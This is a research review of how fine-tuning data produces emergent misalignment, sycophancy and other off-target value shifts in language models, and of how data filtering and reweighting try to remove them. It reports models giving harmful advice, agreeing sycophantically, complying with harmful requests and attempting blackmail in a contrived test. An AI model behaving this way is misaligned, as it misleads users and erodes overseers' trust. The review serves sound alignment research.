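Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers often draw stronger conclusions from misalignment rates than the rates support. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 conversations expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture, with no harmful content. They trained another copy on 200 correct, harmless answers that mentioned excrement. With the usual cutoffs of 30 for alignment and 50 for coherence, 5.88% of the first model's coherent answers were misaligned, as were 4.52% of the second's. Another team had found a rate of 4.01% after training on insecure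 code.

A misalignment rate of about 5% is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned malice from harmful data. Fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to produce such a rate, though. When Vetter and colleagues trained the same model on good medical, legal and security advice, misalignment was at most 0.42% on the same eight questions with the same judge model. The odd preferences may have weakened the model's safety training or strengthened a contrarian character, which would be a real change in disposition. Gupta and colleagues point out that they can't distinguish between these explanations with their experiment.

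The 45% that Paulo and colleagues found is far higher, but they used different questions and a different judge, so the 5% can't be subtracted from it as background. Their test also includes many questions about emergencies and other dangers, which drew the most misaligned answers. Telling someone with chest pain to wait shows broader generalization than giving bad career advice, but it is still bad advice. Answers about what the model would do if it ruled the world are better evidence of its values, and these also became misaligned, though less often.

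There is some evidence that the different kinds of question measure a common disposition. Influence scores computed from one kind also predicted how filtering would affect answers to the others, and using the same kind for scoring and testing gave only a small advantage.

### The choice of judge and threshold

Gupta and colleagues also scored the same answers in different ways and got different misalignment rates. For a model trained on bad legal advice, the rate was 26.9% or 42.0% depending on whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned. Judges often give round scores, so many answers score exactly 30. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, put the rate at 32.7% either way. Changing the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised the rate for the model with unpopular tastes from 3.7% to 8.0%.

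Paulo and colleagues used this kind of averaging. They also removed a sentence telling the judge that the model might be harmful, and the scores hardly changed. Because they used the same judge for every dataset, the difference between 40% and 55% is more trustworthy than either number alone.

### Length and recovery

*An Emergent Mirage* shows how an apparent change in values can come from an accidental difference between datasets. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched their lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

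The team reproduced the original misalignment and does not claim that the effect is unreal. Length is also unlikely to explain Paulo and colleagues' results, since ranking examples by length predicted little. The result is mainly evidence against interpreting a quick fall in the misalignment rate as a lasting change in values.

The misaligned Qwen model also showed no strong change on StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. A model can therefore start giving harmful answers to innocent questions without becoming much more willing to help with harmful requests. The usual misalignment rate measures only the harmful answers to innocent questions.

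### Different behaviors behind the same rate

The eight-behavior benchmark from Domingues and colleagues shows how much a single rate can hide. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and expressed each change as a fraction of the room left for the behavior to get worse:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b' - r_b}{1 - r_b}$$

Here $r_b$ is the rate of behavior $b$ before fine-tuning and $r_b'$ is the rate afterward. If deception rises from 50% to 60%, for example, $\Delta_b$ is 0.2.

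Rates on the usual eight questions predicted the overall amount of misalignment well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but were much less useful for telling which kinds of misalignment a model showed. Among pairs of models with the same rate on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behavior, most often deception. Models trained on one insecure-code dataset averaged a rate of zero on the eight questions, yet their discrimination had risen by 0.18.

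Some of these changes may reflect lost ability rather than changed values. Ministral 3 14B had the largest overall shift, but it also lost almost 7 points on tests of knowledge, math and following instructions. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so some of the smaller differences could be due to the random seed.

Filtering by influence score targets whatever the test measures. Paulo and colleagues broke their results down by type of question but not by type of harmful behavior. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the overall rate of harmful behavior from 45% to 40%, but a particular behavior such as deception could have stayed the same or increased.

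## Filtering data to remove ordinary assistant behaviors

The bad-advice datasets contain only examples written to be harmful. Developers more often have a large, ordinary dataset and a model that has learned a behavior nobody intended. They can look for the examples that caused it, give them a weight of 0 and train again. Rosser and Lee tried this in 2026 for seven behaviors. For most, it worked little better than deleting examples at random.

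### The OLMo 3 experiment

Rosser and Lee started with OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on 100 billion tokens rich in math, code, instructions and written-out reasoning. They fine-tuned this checkpoint with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data that OLMo's developers use to turn it into a reasoning assistant.

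The selected behaviors all became more common after fine-tuning: using bold text and similar formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, favoring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each model's answers to 100 questions per behavior.

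They scored every training example for each behavior in four ways:

- A language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read the example and rated from −5 to 5 how much it could reinforce the behavior, even indirectly.
- A probe, which is a linear classifier on the model's activations, learned to separate synthetic responses that strongly showed the behavior from ones that strongly lacked it. An example's score is $\hat{w} \cdot (h(x) - \mu)$, where $h(x)$ is its average activation, $\mu$ is the average over the dataset and $\hat{w}$ is the direction the classifier learned.
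- An activation score measured how far fine-tuning had moved the model's activations on the example in the same direction as on questions that bring out the behavior.
- EK-FAC gave an ordinary influence score.

Rosser and Lee removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples, retrained from the same checkpoint, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random. Only refusal clearly fell more than it did after random removal. Removing the examples the probe ranked highest also seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model scored like the mid-trained one on every other behavior too, so the training run had probably failed to produce an assistant. For two-sided framing, they also removed data in steps. The behavior declined as the dataset shrank, but using the judge's ranking never reduced it more than random removal did.

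### Feelings, bold text and coding problems

About 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Removing the top-ranked 10% deletes about 2,500 examples, enough to include all 50, yet the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. The ranking could have missed some of the 50, so deleting every keyword match would be a cleaner test.

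To reduce bold text, Rosser and Lee edited the examples instead of changing their weight. They removed the asterisks that mark bold, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. The headings and lists left in the data may have been enough to keep the model using bold, if it had already learned that bold text goes with them.

This result needs a proper replication. A commenter who made a quick attempt at one with Claude's help reported that removing bold from the right part of the data did reduce the model's use of it. The commenter also found that the model used bold in 69% of answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original result, though a different prompt format or different questions could explain the gap.

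Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Nearly all of the behaviors appeared anyway, including the liberal lean. Bold text and the validation of feelings were weaker than with the full data, and refusal did not increase. The liberal lean is an off-target shift, since coding problems have little to do with politics, and a developer couldn't prevent it by giving every political example a weight of 0.

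Refusal did depend on particular examples. When Rosser and Lee trained a model on the coding data plus the 25% of examples that ranked highest for refusal, refusal returned and was even stronger than in the model trained on the full data without the top 10%.

### A control with risky financial advice

The filtering might have failed because the scores were bad. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, used each method to remove 6,000 examples, and measured emergent misalignment using 100 answers to each of eight questions.

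| Removal method | Misalignment rate | Share of the financial examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 0% |
| Random | 13.9% | 50% |
| EK-FAC | 12.2% | 71% |
| Activation score | 6.1% | 68% |
| Probe | 2.7% | 76% |
| Language-model judge | 0% | 97% |
| Known source of each example | 0% | 100% |

The judge and the probe clearly work here, while EK-FAC beats random removal by about one standard error for samples of this size. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the financial examples than the activation score did, but left twice as much misalignment. This makes sense if harmful examples differ in their effects, as Paulo and colleagues found with bad advice.

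But the control was much easier than the main experiment. Half of the data caused the misalignment, and each method could delete exactly that many examples. In the main experiment, nobody knew how many examples mattered, and the methods could delete at most a quarter of the data. The judge's instructions also fit some behaviors poorly. They listed signs to look for, such as deference, hedging and uncritical compliance, which could plausibly encourage a model to validate feelings but have little to do with bold text. So the judge's failure on formatting is weaker evidence than its perfect score in the control might suggest.

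### Taught or elicited?

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviors through a weak signal spread over most of the data, or the model may already have learned an assistant persona that includes these behaviors and that almost any assistant-like data will elicit.

Under both explanations, filtering fails because the remaining examples are enough to produce the behavior. Suppose $n$ supporting examples produce a behavior of strength $1 - e^{-n/2000}$. If all 25,000 examples support it, deleting a quarter of them leaves the strength above 0.999. An influence score estimates the slope of this curve, which is close to zero at that point for every example, so ranking examples by score may produce mostly noise. If only 2,500 examples support the behavior, its strength is 0.71, and deleting them all brings it to zero.

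The explanations make different predictions about the mid-trained model, before any fine-tuning. Comparing that model with the fine-tuned one is hard because it often goes off topic. Only 14.5% of its answers were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 49% after Rosser and Lee's fine-tuning and 98% for the official fine-tuned model. A habit could therefore seem to appear during fine-tuning just because the model had started to answer the question.

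To correct for this, they started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," and, in a separate test, counted only the usable answers. Both changes brought its results closer to the fine-tuned model's on most behaviors and closed the gap entirely on some. A clear gap remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings, which coding data had also reproduced least well.

In another test, they cut off the official model's answers just before a behavior appeared and had the mid-trained model continue. The mid-trained model usually showed the same behavior, except for validating feelings and refusing. This is good evidence that fine-tuning mostly brings out habits the model already has, such as two-sided framing, although the official model's opening words could have steered the continuation toward the behavior.

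Validating feelings is harder to explain, because fine-tuning seems to teach it, yet filtering didn't remove it. The mid-training data may be the reason. It already includes the Tulu 3 collection, which OLMo's developers reused for the fine-tuning data, so an example deleted from fine-tuning may still be in mid-training. A commenter said more broadly that OLMo's mid-training already looks a lot like fine-tuning.

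Rosser and Lee therefore repeated part of the experiment from the checkpoint before mid-training, fine-tuning for four times as long. Filtering worked somewhat better from this checkpoint, especially for validating feelings when 10% of the data was removed, and training on coding data alone reproduced less of the full assistant behavior. Mid-training seems to explain some, but not all, of the resistance to filtering. Models that scored lower on the behaviors often also scored lower as assistants, so some of the improvement may just reflect less successful training.

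Another commenter suspected that both explanations are partly right, and that features no reader would notice are spread across the text and strengthen a particular persona, along with its other preferences. The commenter had seen a similar effect in "phantom transfer" experiments, where a trait such as a fondness for Catholicism survived the removal of every example that seemed to carry it. Someone on the study's side replied that the signal there may be subtle but meaningful, and that an expert on Catholicism might notice each document slightly favoring it. The difference matters in practice because a better judge could find subtle meaning but not features that are unreadable in principle.

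### Preference data where filtering worked

Filtering did remove an unplanned behavior from an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), also titled *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied how direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, changed the model. After SFT, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but usually complied when the user added "(no more than 50 words)".

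Xiao and Aranguri built a probe from 150 prompts of this kind. For each prompt, they subtracted the average activations on the SFT model's refusal from those on the DPO model's harmful answer, and then averaged the differences into one vector $v$. They scored each training pair by the cosine similarity between $v$ and the difference between its preferred response $y^+$ and its rejected response $y^-$:

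$$s(x) = \cos\big(v,\; a(x, y^+) - a(x, y^-)\big)$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, such as the topic.

The highest-scoring pairs contained crude or explicit requests, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, and the preferred response complied while the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut the harmful response rate by 63% on 120 real user prompts. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs instead cut the rate by 78% but slightly reduced math performance.

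The responses came from 20 language models. Removing every pair that involved any of four suspect models worked best, with a reduction of 84%. But each ranking method produced a different set of four, so a developer can't assume that this shortcut will identify the right models.

### The same probe on sycophancy

A later experiment shows that filtering can fail for preference data too. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried the same probe method on OLMo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked factual questions that the model could answer correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs, out of about 260,000, did not make the model switch less often.

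The preference data nevertheless caused the behavior. In about half of the pairs, a large Qwen model had written the preferred response and a very small one the rejected response, and the large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on only these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Training on them with the labels reversed produced a rate of 0.6%, well below the rate before DPO.

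Yet the pairs contain no explicit examples of the behavior. A search found only 11 pairs in which a user corrected a fact, and in those the user had good reason to. Preferred responses were no more likely than rejected ones to generally agree with the user. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs produced the full effect, so a developer could delete over 70% of the dataset at random without weakening the effect.

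This shows that preference data can teach a behavior through a signal spread over a whole dataset. It is weaker evidence about the behaviors Rosser and Lee studied, because SFT on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy. Much of the signal seems to lie in the contrast between the preferred and rejected responses, which SFT data lack.

### When a few examples matter

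Filtering worked when the data contained explicit examples of the behavior and the model rarely showed it without them. Refusal in OLMo 3 and harmful compliance in OLMo 2 met both conditions. Sycophantic agreement did not, because the data had no explicit examples to remove, and neither did two-sided framing, which the mid-trained model already showed.

The same dataset can contain both kinds of behavior. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* found that OLMo 3's preference data also make models more willing to comply with certain harmful requests. According to Ai2, which develops OLMo, researchers could trace the increase to individual preference pairs.

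Filtering can fail even when the data contains explicit examples to remove. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of OLMo's prompts. When trained on responses written by a newer Gemini model, it expressed doubt that the year was really 2026 and attempted blackmail in a contrived test. It rarely did either when trained on the original OLMo responses to the same prompts. The newer model's responses must have taught or selected these traits, because pretraining and the prompts were the same.

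Date confusion became steadily more common as the share of Gemini responses rose. Dropping the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date had almost no effect on the confusion, but keeping those prompts and replacing only their Gemini responses with OLMo's largely removed it. The same was true of blackmail when these two changes were made to 540 prompts where a response involved roleplay.

After an example is deleted, the model's behavior on similar prompts depends on what it generalizes from the rest of the data, whereas replacing the response trains a different behavior on those prompts. This may be why Luo and colleagues also changed behavior more reliably by rewriting responses than by reweighting them.

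### Judges, probes and influence scores

EK-FAC's poor result in Rosser and Lee's control seems to conflict with its success on bad advice. The number of examples each experiment removed explains part of the difference. When half of the data is harmful and a method can remove that many examples, the best strategy is to identify every harmful one, and the judge nearly did. In Paulo and colleagues' equal mix of good and bad advice, each method removed only a fifth of the data, so EK-FAC could slightly outperform a near-perfect classifier even though about 4% of the examples it removed were good advice.

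EK-FAC also sorted the examples better in that experiment. It ranked a bad example above a good one 91.7% of the time. Assuming bell-shaped scores, that would put about 84% of the bad examples in the top half, compared with 71% in Rosser and Lee's control.

It probably helped that Paulo and colleagues contrasted better and worse answers to the same question. Their good and bad examples also had the same format, and they divided each gradient by its size. Rosser and Lee mixed two unrelated sources, so differences in length and style could easily have affected the scores. Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time.

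No method was best in every experiment. When Xiao and Aranguri removed 30,000 pairs in the OLMo 2 study, the probe did better than a toxicity judge and a gradient method, but both did better than the probe at the smallest number of removals. A probe can also miss data that cause a behavior without resembling it, as Kowal and colleagues found with math mistakes.

The probe was the cheapest way to score all the OLMo 2 pairs, at about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method (EK-FAC) and $500 for the judge. EK-FAC's cost per behavior falls when a developer studies several behaviors, because most of the cost is in estimating the curvature, which only has to be done once. In the OLMo 3 experiment, retraining cost more than any of the scoring methods, so Rosser and Lee could test only a few ways of removing data.

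All of these comparisons start from a behavior someone already knew to look for. Ai2 says that Goodfire's later work on the preference data grouped the changes that training would cause without anyone naming them first. One group involved fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. Preference training had made OLMo more willing to write such stories, and no standard safety test would have checked for that.

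## Which other values move when one value is emphasized

Researchers can look for off-target shifts more broadly by training a model on examples of one value and then measuring many others. This is the most extreme form of emphasis, because examples of every other value have zero weight. These experiments don't show what happens at intermediate weights, and the shifts may not simply scale down, as Dubiński and colleagues found with insecure code.

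### Training on one value and testing 66

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The values include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone and leaving out padding. They trained four base models on one value at a time. Two were Olmo 3 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two were Qwen3 models (8 and 30 billion).

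They used two training methods, DPO and SFT alone. For DPO, they searched six public preference datasets for pairs in which one response followed a value much more closely than the other. They found enough pairs for 49 of the 66 values and used 4,000 for each, with no pair used twice. Before DPO, each model went through SFT on about 20,000 examples unrelated to any of the 66 values. For SFT alone, another Qwen model wrote 5,000 examples of each value, and they trained the base models directly on those examples.

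The test scenarios force a choice between two values. In one, a user who has just seen a frost warning asks whether to prune their roses and demands a yes or no. The model can give a confident answer or admit that the answer depends on local conditions. The team generated 20 scenarios for each of 2,029 pairs of values, and 11,188 scenarios passed the quality checks. A judge model scored how well each response followed the values in conflict.

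Let $a$ be a model's average score for value $v_2$, between 0 and 1, and let $a'$ be its score after training on value $v_1$. The generalization score is

$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

$G$ expresses an increase as a share of the room left for improvement, and a decrease as a share of the original score. Suppose training a model to leave out padding raises its score for avoiding a preachy tone from 0.60 to 0.70. Then $G = 0.10/0.40 = 0.25$. If the same training lowers its score for presenting several ethical perspectives from 0.60 to 0.45, then $G = -0.15/0.60 = -0.25$.

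An older version of the score always divides by $1-a$, which exaggerates decreases from a high starting point. A fall from 0.95 to 0.75 would score −4 under that version and −0.21 under this one. The choice hardly affects the order of the results, since every version Liu and colleagues compared had a rank correlation of at least 0.96 with theirs.

Training usually strengthened the intended value, with an average score between 0.26 and 0.42 depending on the model and method, but other values also moved a lot. In the Qwen3-8B models trained with DPO, the trained value had an average score of 0.33, while the other values changed by an average of 0.18 in either direction. Each value appears in about 340 scenarios, so sampling noise probably explains little of these changes.

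Some of the off-target shift may be common to all the training runs, especially with SFT, which started from base models that had not yet learned to answer as an assistant. Training on randomly chosen examples would show how much of the shift occurs regardless of which value is emphasized. The scenarios also measure priorities, so a lower score for a value can mean that the model now ranks a competing value higher, even if it still follows the lower-scoring value when the two don't conflict.

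### Predicting which values will move

Training a model for every value takes a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues tested whether a less compute-intensive measure of similarity between two values could predict $G$. They computed a persona direction for each value from responses that supported or opposed it, then measured the cosine similarity between directions. As a baseline, they used a standard text-embedding model to compare the values' written descriptions.

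Persona directions had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the matrix of scores, compared with 0.05 for text descriptions. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, persona directions would pick the larger of two random shifts about 65% of the time, and descriptions would do so about 52% of the time. Two values with similar descriptions can therefore respond very differently to training. Embedding example responses instead of descriptions worked much better, even with the same embedding model, though not as well as using activations.

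The team gives a ceiling of 0.89, which would correspond to about 86%. There is a ceiling because similarity is symmetric but training effects are not. If training on honesty raises tact by 0.3 and training on tact raises honesty by 0.1, any symmetric measure must predict the same effect for both. The ceiling accounts only for this asymmetry, so noise in training or judging could lower the highest achievable correlation further.

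Most of the gap between 0.45 and 0.89 remains unexplained. Computing the directions from the actual DPO training pairs improved the predictions only slightly, so better data doesn't seem to close the gap. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of a shift or show how similar two values must be before training on one stops harming the other. A developer could use persona directions to decide which side effects to test first, but would still need to run the tests.

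Results from another model are a much better guide to these shifts. Matrices from different models trained with the same method had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.94, so a developer could measure the shifts in a 7-billion-parameter model and expect a similar pattern in a 32-billion-parameter one. The influence scores of Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, often disagreed between models. Averaging over thousands of examples of a value may remove much of that disagreement.

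The pattern depends more on the training method. Even for the same base model, the DPO and SFT matrices had correlations of only 0.58 to 0.69. The DPO and SFT runs also differed in data and starting point, so the loss function may not be the cause.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 64 random sets of six values. To test how firmly a model held to its set, they inserted a response that violated one of the values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and had the user ask to hear more. Models were more likely to return to their values when the persona directions of the six values were similar (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions had no clear relationship with whether models returned to them. Emphasizing values with similar persona directions may therefore make a model hold to each of them more firmly, though presumably this would also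 apply to a set of bad values.

### Predicting how far a persona spreads

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studied one trait across subjects instead of comparing different values. The researchers fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or on sycophantic answers about law or medicine. They then measured the same trait in subjects outside the training data, such as cooking, cybersecurity and finance.

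They varied the learning rate, number of epochs, amount of data and other settings, and plotted the rate of the trait in the new subject against its rate in the training subject. The points fell close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which replaces a rate with the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{new}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{train})$$

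For example, suppose $\alpha = -0.3$ and $\beta = 0.6$. If half of a model's medical answers are unsafe ($\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$), the formula predicts that 38% of its home-repair answers will be unsafe. If 84% of its medical answers are unsafe ($\Phi^{-1}(0.84) \approx 1$), the prediction rises to 62%.

Unlike a persona direction, this method can make predictions only after someone has trained the model and measured the trait in the training subject. It also needs results from earlier models to fit the line. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method by fitting each line on four of the models and predicting the result for the fifth. The median $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect prediction, was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both.

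For unsafe advice, 7 of the 50 predictions were worse than guessing the new model's average. Most of the models had similar slopes from extreme sports to medicine, between 0.39 and 0.66, but OLMo 3's was only 0.16. The worst prediction was also for OLMo 3, from extreme sports to cooking, with an $R^2$ of −6.81. Its rate of unsafe cooking advice varied little between runs, so even a moderate error looked very large by comparison.

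The line also must be refitted for each judge. On 547,156 answers about medicine and home repair, a judge using the team's own safety instructions labeled 25.4% unsafe, while one using the rubric from the original insecure-code experiment labeled 4.3%. The relationship was approximately linear with both judges, so it is more trustworthy than the rates.

Changing the learning rate, weight decay or LoRA rank mostly preserved the relationship between how much unsafe advice a model learned and how much it spread to other subjects. These settings reduced the spread only by making the model learn less of the advice. This agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs but not with their insecure-code runs, in which a lower learning rate removed much more of the misalignment than of the coding skill. In the advice experiments, the behavior in the new subject is nearly the same as in the training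 data, which could make the two harder to separate.

Training only the last three layers changed the slope. When the rate of unsafe advice in the training subject was at least 50%, these runs had a lower rate in the new subject 94% of the time than runs that trained only the first three layers and had almost the same rate in the training subject. The median difference was 28 percentage points, but across all rates it was only 2. The choice of layers made little difference for sycophancy, which spread to new subjects almost completely either way.

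### When values change during post-training

To study when a model's values change, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during post-training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. For each topic, they measured how much the probability of a stance changed and how early in training it neared its highest or lowest level.

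Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability was close to its peak after 9% of training, about a quarter of the way through the first of three epochs. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 0.15.

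The datasets already had these leanings. On topics like those in the test, 72% of the sampled WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the datasets' effect on political stances is an off-target shift. Choosing between two general datasets, or changing their relative weights, can therefore change a model's stances without anyone intending it.

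Preference training on two standard datasets changed the stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which seems to understate it. On one dataset, support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and by 0.27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO. In most pairs, though, the preferred and rejected responses took similar stances and differed mainly in style, so the training signal contained little information about values.

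To test this explanation, the team had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposed response to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained models to prefer one side or the other. With DPO, training Llama 3 3B to prefer the supportive responses raised its support for immigration by 0.53. Training it to prefer the opposed responses moved it only part of the way toward opposition, which it had rarely expressed after SFT. SimPO raised support by 0.15, while PPO had almost no effect in either direction, probably because it penalizes distance from the SFT model. Weakening that penalty allowed larger shifts.

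The same preference data can have a large effect or almost none, depending on the training algorithm. SFT doesn't always determine a model's final dispositions, since DPO made OLMo 3 much more sycophantic in Blank and colleagues' experiments.

### Training for warmth

Developers often want an assistant to sound warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how training for warmth affects a model's answers. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT responses from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models on the rewritten responses for two epochs.

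The warm models gave wrong answers to questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine more often than the original models, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

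As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models performed about as well as the originals or better. This suggests that the warm style, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the errors. Asking the original models in a system prompt to be warm also increased errors, but less consistently.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), by contrast, uses same-data controls and attributes much of the damage from fine-tuning on these conversations to the change in the kind of training data rather than to the warm rewriting. The two results may be compatible, because a cold rewrite also changes the data, and making the responses more direct could have offset some of the damage from the conversations themselves. The best baseline for the effect of warmth is therefore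 a model trained on the unrewritten responses. Warmth may still do some harm, since reinforcement learning for empathy also weakened factual recall in the 2026 study.

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) found that emphasizing any of 15 values, including privacy and legality, made models more validating. Related values also rose, so models talked more about innovation when creativity was emphasized and more about fairness when justice was. But these models had both DPO training and a system prompt that asked for the value, and the prompt probably caused most of the effect. In the models that were already assistants, training alone raised the share of answers expressing the target value by less than 2 percentage points on average, while the prompt alone raised it by 13 to 51 points.

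Emphasizing creativity also made the models comply with more harmful requests than emphasizing violence or deception did. This comparison is weak evidence about the values themselves, because the creativity dataset had almost 31,000 pairs and the violence dataset had only 637.

### Changed values, lost ability and changed style

When a judge marks a warm model as agreeing with a false claim, the model's values may have changed so that it prioritizes agreement over accuracy. But the same result can occur without a change in values if the model has forgotten the fact or corrected the claim so gently that the judge missed the correction.

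General ability tests are the usual check for forgetting. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and math problems, except for the smallest, Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. But a model can keep its score on multiple-choice questions and still get worse at recalling facts in its own words, so it is better to test the same facts in the same format.

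Ibrahim and colleagues asked each question with and without the user's wrong suggestion. If a model answers correctly without the suggestion and wrongly with it, the error comes from the suggestion rather than from missing knowledge. This comparison works well for a single question, but averages over many questions can mislead. Suppose a wrong suggestion lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by 2 in two models. A model that is right 95% of the time falls to 72%, while one that has partly forgotten the facts and is right 80% of the time falls to 35%. The second model looks almost twice as sycophantic, although the suggestion affected both equally. Comparing only questions that both models answer equally reliably without the suggestion would remove this problem.

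The warm models wrote shorter answers, and longer answers tended to be more accurate, but adjusting for length reduced the gap in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Mukherjee and colleagues had their judge label incoherent answers separately and dropped any test in which a quarter or more of the answers were incoherent, so that badly damaged models wouldn't count as safe or unsafe. They also found that training later layers reduced the spread of a reading-comprehension skill to new kinds of text, so that effect isn't specific to personas.

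Style is a bigger problem for the stance measurements in *Value Drifts*. A model that learns to write "there are many views on this" will count as neutral, even if it would still favor one side when forced to choose. Liu and colleagues' forced choices are less affected by style because the judge scores what the model does for the user. Some of their values, such as avoiding padding, are themselves matters of style, so style and value don't need to be separated there.

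Reversing the preference labels is one of the strongest controls for testing whether training changed a model's values. Bhatia and colleagues trained one model to prefer the supportive responses and another to prefer the opposed ones. Both models saw the same prompts and responses, so general forgetting or exposure to a new style is unlikely to explain a difference in their stances afterward. SFT has no rejected response to swap, so the closest equivalent is to write two answers to every prompt, matched in length and tone, and train a separate model on each set.

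## Computing weights that aim at a chosen change

A developer can choose how a model should change and then compute the example weights that should produce that change. The experiments on warmth and single values worked in the opposite order, changing the data first and then measuring how the model changed. The simplest goal is a lower loss on a small set of trusted examples. A more detailed goal specifies how much each of several behaviors should increase or decrease.

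### Learning weights from a validation set

Bilevel methods solve two nested problems. The inner problem trains the model with a given set of weights. The outer problem adjusts the weights so that the trained model does well on a validation set, which contains examples of the wanted behavior:

$$\min_{w}\; L_{val}(\theta^*(w)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

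By the chain rule, changing one weight changes the validation loss by

$$\frac{\partial L_{val}}{\partial w_i} = \nabla L_{val}(\theta^*) \cdot \frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial w_i}$$

The second factor is hard to compute because it describes how the fully trained parameters respond to a weight. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) describes two common approaches. Implicit differentiation uses the curvature of the inner loss, which makes the result proportional to an influence score for the validation loss. Unrolled differentiation works backward through the inner training steps. The paper proposes changing one weight at a time and observing how the trained model changes, which requires neither approach. For data weights, this method requires solving the inner problem again for every weight at every update.

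Mengye Ren and colleagues proposed a much cheaper approximation in 2018. Instead of training to the end, the trainer takes a single trial step on a small batch:

$$\hat\theta(w) = \theta - \eta \sum_i w_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

Starting from weights of zero, raising $w_i$ changes the validation loss after this step at a rate of $-\eta\,\nabla L_{val}\cdot\nabla\ell_i$. The trainer therefore sets

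$$w_i \propto \max\big(0,\; \nabla L_{val}(\theta)\cdot\nabla \ell_i(\theta)\big)$$

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1, discards the trial step and uses the weights to take the real step. This calculation is the first-order formula with the validation loss as the behavior, and the trainer repeats it at every step.

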